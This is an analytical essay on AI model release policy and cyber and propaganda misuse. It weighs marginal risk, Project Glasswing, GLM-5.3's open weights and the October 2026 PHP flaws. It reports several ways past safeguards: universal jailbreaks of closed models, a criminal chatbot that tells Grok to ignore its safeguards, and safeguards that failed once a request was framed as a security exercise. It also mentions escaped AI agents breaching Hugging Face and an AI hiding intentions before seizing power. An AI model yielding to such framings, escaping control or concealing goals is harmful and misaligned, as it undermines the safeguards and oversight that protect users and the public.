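Restraint by the leading developers has delayed public access to equivalent models by between a few months and a little over two years. Whether the delay reduced harm depends on what attackers and defenders could do in the meantime. Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for judging this in 2020, while people were still debating GPT-2. They wrote it for researchers deciding whether to publish dangerous work, but the same factors apply to a company deciding whether to release a model.

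### Who gains from publication?

Publishing a discovery does little to help attackers who would have made it themselves or learned it from other criminals anyway, or people who can't use it. An attacker may need only a finished program, but using a theoretical paper may take a laboratory and years of training. Research meant for protection can also help attackers. For example, the design of a spam detector shows spammers what to avoid.

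Defenders, too, may already know what is published or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key lock systems. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have required changing the locks in every building by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from a field where publishing a flaw usually gets it repaired.

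Software flaws are common, and attackers have a fair chance of finding one without help. Programmers can often write a repair, or patch, within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

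Machine-written propaganda is much harder to fix. No software update can stop readers from trusting fluent writing, and readers who learn to distrust it may start to doubt true reports as well. Detectors are of limited help. When the Grover team filtered its model's fake articles through a detector, the articles that passed were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them. A government may employ people who could build a text generator, but many smaller groups could only use a finished one. Large social media companies also employ AI researchers, so they would probably have learned of the methods without publication.

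An attacker needs materials and laboratory skills as well as biological knowledge, which limits how many people could use that knowledge. But defenders may gain nothing from its publication. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and knowing how to make a similar virus would not produce one. If scientists could develop a treatment in a reasonable time, publication might favour defenders.

A delay is worth more where a fix exists, as a simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose criminals will eventually get a tool that exploits a certain flaw, and will then break into a constant share of the unrepaired servers each month. Owners start repairing their servers today, and the number still unrepaired halves every h months. If the criminals get the tool d months later than they otherwise would, the total number of break-ins falls to this fraction of what it would have been:

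2^(−d/h)

If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, a six-month delay prevents three-quarters of the break-ins. If repairing half takes them two years, the same delay prevents only 16%. If nobody can repair anything, criminals start six months later, and the delay prevents 5% of the harm over ten years. Speeding up repairs can therefore matter as much as lengthening the delay.

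Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mostly of AI that imitates people. By 2026, some of the most closely guarded models could attack software. Fixes are easiest to make in software, so if a delay reduces any kind of harm, it should reduce harm from hacking.

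### The argument from marginal risk

The main objection to withholding models is that it can prevent only the harm a release would have added. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating that added harm. The first three are to name the threat and the people behind it, establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models, and describe existing defences. The other three are to look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state any assumptions.

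"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, against a framework for assessing how much risk open models add to existing technology. It found six of them incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open-weight models had made society less safe. Email filters, for example, can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Much of what models say about dangerous pathogens is also on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that a language model gave people seeking such information no significant advantage over internet access alone.

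Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically. Hackers had used other automated tools to do this for years, and the researchers knew of no evidence that any had succeeded with an open-weight model. Defenders could also use the models, and they had better access to their own systems. But the researchers found that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt the generators to depict a particular victim and run them on a phone.

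This usefully corrects the assumption that every new model is a new danger. But a lack of evidence that a model adds harm doesn't show that it adds none, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the research was insufficient for most threats. The biology studies also tested models that are now very old. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

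Their low rating for software flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance. The first assumption has held for defenders who can get the best closed models, since AISI puts open-weight models several months behind in hacking. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* argues for acting quickly on the same grounds, because defenders can give an AI agent their own code and a frontier model, while attackers with an open-weight model have neither. The second assumption looks much less safe after Mythos Preview.

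Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, and their safeguards vary widely. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai used hundreds of universal jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Another non-profit, SaferAI, gave hacking tasks to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which refused none of them, and to Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. An open release therefore adds more danger when the closed alternative is Opus 4.7 than when it is a model anyone can jailbreak.

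Sceptics made the marginal-risk argument about Mythos Preview too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it, often more cheaply, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. Lawfare described how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, had used older models, including open-weight ones, to look for unknown flaws. These examples weaken the case for restricting a model because it can find flaws. Just Security argued that Mythos stands out more for its ability to exploit flaws by itself, possibly within minutes or hours of finding them. Exploiting flaws used to take skilled people a long time, and that delay probably protected many known flaws from attack.

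### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A more thorough search could explain some of that difference.

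Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been repaired in total, because publishing details early would help attackers. However, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

More is known about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and had outside security firms check many of the results. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. That count was early, because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

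Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview. This supports the sceptics' view that defenders didn't need Mythos Preview for much of the work. It also suggests that progress now depends more on how many people are available to check and install repairs than on the quality of the model. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patched software to users.

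Progress in fixing open-source software was still slow at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined the public records when the project was almost five months old. By then, Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 findings. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

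Either number is under 2% of the findings, which makes the project look worse than it was, because nobody had yet checked most of them and some would turn out to be mistakes. A fairer measure is the share fixed among the roughly 2,500 findings that had reached a maintainer, which was about 8% by the ledger's count and about a sixth by the dashboard's. Maintainers sometimes disagreed with Claude about the findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed one real vulnerability from five reports. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

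Security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The need to protect unrepaired software partly justifies the secrecy, but only until a patch is widely installed. The mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard months later also supports his complaint.

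Attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of discovered flaws, according to Just Security, so fixing thousands of flaws doesn't prevent thousands of attacks. At that rate, attackers would have exploited 500 to 600 of the partners' first 10,000. The true figure could be higher now that AI makes attacks easier to build, or lower if attackers would never have found most of the flaws. Glasswing very probably prevented some break-ins, but nobody has a sound estimate of how many.

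### What changed when GLM-5.3 became downloadable

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had trained the model to find software flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Anthropic reported that patching one serious flaw takes two weeks on average, so the partners can't have repaired much before the weights were published.

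Z.ai defended its decision to publish, Baptista and Chen report. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Even in the summer, Project Glasswing had only about 200 member organisations. The Stimson Center, in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, likewise called the restrictions on Mythos excessive and thought they would probably harm security in the long run. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

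Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates this because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Papadatos is right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument works well for organisations such as Hugging Face, because open weights help defenders most when they have skilled staff to use them.

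*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, provides the clearest measurement of what attackers gained. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it, and that code can reveal the flaw. The researchers tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit such flaws before users received the fix. The model built a working attack for each of the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let its operator read files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page.

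Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, so an attacker who needs a day or two to develop an attack could still have several days to use it. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers, although they had told the model it was doing a security exercise. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000.

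The study is good evidence of marginal risk. Until recently, an attack like this required either special access to a restricted model or a lot of time and expertise. A criminal with GLM-5.3 needs much less time and expertise. But the $1,000 figure leaves out most of the effort. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preparing a realistic test environment. They also made no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall, and the experiment itself helped defenders, because the attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on an unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

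The results also make Project Glasswing's record less clear. Mozilla had repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help, yet a weaker model could still break into the browser five months later. Flaws remain even after a large round of repairs, and each repair gives attackers a hint about a flaw they can exploit until users install the update.

### The flaws of October 2026

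In the third week of October, so many serious flaws became public that people started calling the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of them, including flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab and some Linux flaws that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Together called PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker take control of a server without a password.

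Defenders had found both flaws with closed models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both. PHP's maintainers then spent about two months preparing the fix with OpenAI, Cloudflare and others. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the problem "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said AI had found it before attackers did.

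A fairly small group kept the PHP flaws secret for two months, but leaks exposed them before most website owners could protect their sites. PHP's maintainers had planned to publish the patch on 22 October and brought it forward to the 21st because of the leaks. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the attack, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours before the agreed time. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official patch came out.

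An outside audit had noted one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation left it alone because it had more urgent problems and nobody could work out how to exploit it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers could have had the knowledge but lacked the capacity to apply it until AI supplied that capacity. An estimate of marginal risk that counted the flaw as already known would have left out most of the change.

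Attackers did cause some harm. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI in its attack. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that intruders reached password data at a European government body, with signs that they had used AI agents. However, much of the visible disruption came from owners taking many websites, including government ones, offline as a precaution. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that these shutdowns don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

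The number of disclosed flaws depends mostly on how hard people look for them, and defenders had been looking much harder since April. The surge is therefore weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was responsible, even though its weights had come out less than two months before most of these flaws became public. Security companies found the two flaws that caused the most trouble using closed models. Publicly available closed models had also improved a lot since the spring, so an attacker who used AI may have jailbroken one of them instead of using GLM-5.3. The leak would have started a rush to attack PHP servers whichever model people had.

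The surge doesn't rule out a role for open-weight models either. Investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on a private computer. One exception came in July 2025, when Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported on malicious software that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The software used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands to run on infected computers. It connected to the model through Hugging Face's service, so the connection was easier to trace and Hugging Face could have cut it off. The attackers could have avoided both risks by running Qwen on their own machines.

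The events of October also showed how hard it is to get a fix to everyone who needs it. The volunteer project Alpine Linux had installed the new version of GitLab, but after someone tried to break into its GitLab server, it found that it was still exposed because the flaw was in the underlying programming language (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). Alpine's volunteers knew a great deal about software and had tried to fix the problem promptly. A small business or a hospital would probably do worse.

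### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

Shortly before the October surge, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who often writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to lead to more break-ins, but thought this would be "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

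Lambert was responding to strong predictions. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states, and Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert did take the danger more seriously than some earlier scares about open models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he had already accepted that the threat to computer systems was more tangible than the hypothetical risks once raised about GPT-4.

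Lambert (2026) revisited his claim at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous, and noted that he is not a security expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for a costly change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. The attack on Firefox did not change his mind, because an attacker would still have to complete several more steps to do any harm, starting with getting people to visit the page.

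Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, takes nearly the opposite view and applies it to an even weaker open model. Saxe argues that criminal hacking is an industry with many specialised jobs and that no single task holds it back, so a private AI system that helps with most of those jobs could transform the industry without being the best at any. Criminals could run teams of AI agents on their own machines, where no company would see them, and direct them through a whole break-in. If Saxe is right, the number of newly discovered flaws is a poor guide to the danger, because much of the criminals' gain would come from committing familiar crimes faster.

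Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models to hack people, perhaps causing billions of dollars in damage, but considers this bearable. Hacking is already common, and its damage is visible, so governments could still act after seeing it. An AI planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be far more dangerous. This is a reasonable argument about which risks demand action in advance, but people would still be hacked before governments acted, and acting later would not recover weights that had already been downloaded.

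The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release support Lambert's view less than they seem to. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet searched with a model of that kind. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had been repairing the most important programs for more than four months. September could have been quiet because Project Glasswing worked, because GLM-5.3 was too weak to do much damage, or because criminals needed more than a month to adapt their methods. The slow repair of open-source software is evidence against Glasswing being the main reason, but the partners' own repairs, which are mostly unpublished, may have mattered more.

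Lambert seems right that GLM-5.3 caused no collapse, at least through October, but the delay may still have been useful. A few months' warning could have prevented many ordinary break-ins, even if civilisation was never at stake, and by Lambert's own account an open Mythos would have led to more of them.

### Propaganda and fraud

In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and phishing messages in bulk. In 2023 Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make propaganda cheaper and harder to recognise. The prediction about cost has held up best. Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren tested it in *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 study of a news website with ties to Russia that started using an OpenAI model in 2023. They found that the model mainly saved labour. After adopting the model, the site published more articles on a wider range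 of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Propagandists have also started running models on their own machines, where no provider can cut off their access. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported on CopyCop, a Russian network that had set up at least 200 new fake news sites since March. The network ran uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 itself instead of relying on Western AI companies. Access controls may have encouraged it to switch, although they also made its work a little harder.

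Still, open weights probably haven't transformed propaganda. Even the Russian operation in Latin America, which OpenAI rated highly for reach, used ChatGPT mostly for office work. Propagandists can use a language model to fill 200 websites with text, but they still need people to visit them. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that analysts should look at every step of a threat, because the cost of writing may not be what limits it.

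Criminals adopted downloadable models for fraud fairly early. In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext examined WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals whose seller said it was based on the open-weight model GPT-J. The chatbot wrote a convincing message pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, found two newer products sold under that name. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other used xAI's closed model Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. Sellers evidently use both open-weight and closed models, so withholding weights would have done little to hinder some of them.

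Published cases of misuse make closed models look worse, relative to open-weight models, than they are. OpenAI publishes cases that it finds on ChatGPT, but nobody can compile such reports for models that criminals run on their own computers, so a low count of known cases is weak evidence that people rarely misuse open-weight models.

The timing suggests that holding back GPT-2 prevented little propaganda. The Russian-linked website adopted AI almost four years after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, and it chose a much better model. Other propagandists may have started earlier without anyone noticing. But if most were that slow, the delay of several months in 2019 ended long before they would have used the model. Readers also had no equivalent of a software patch to protect themselves during the delay.
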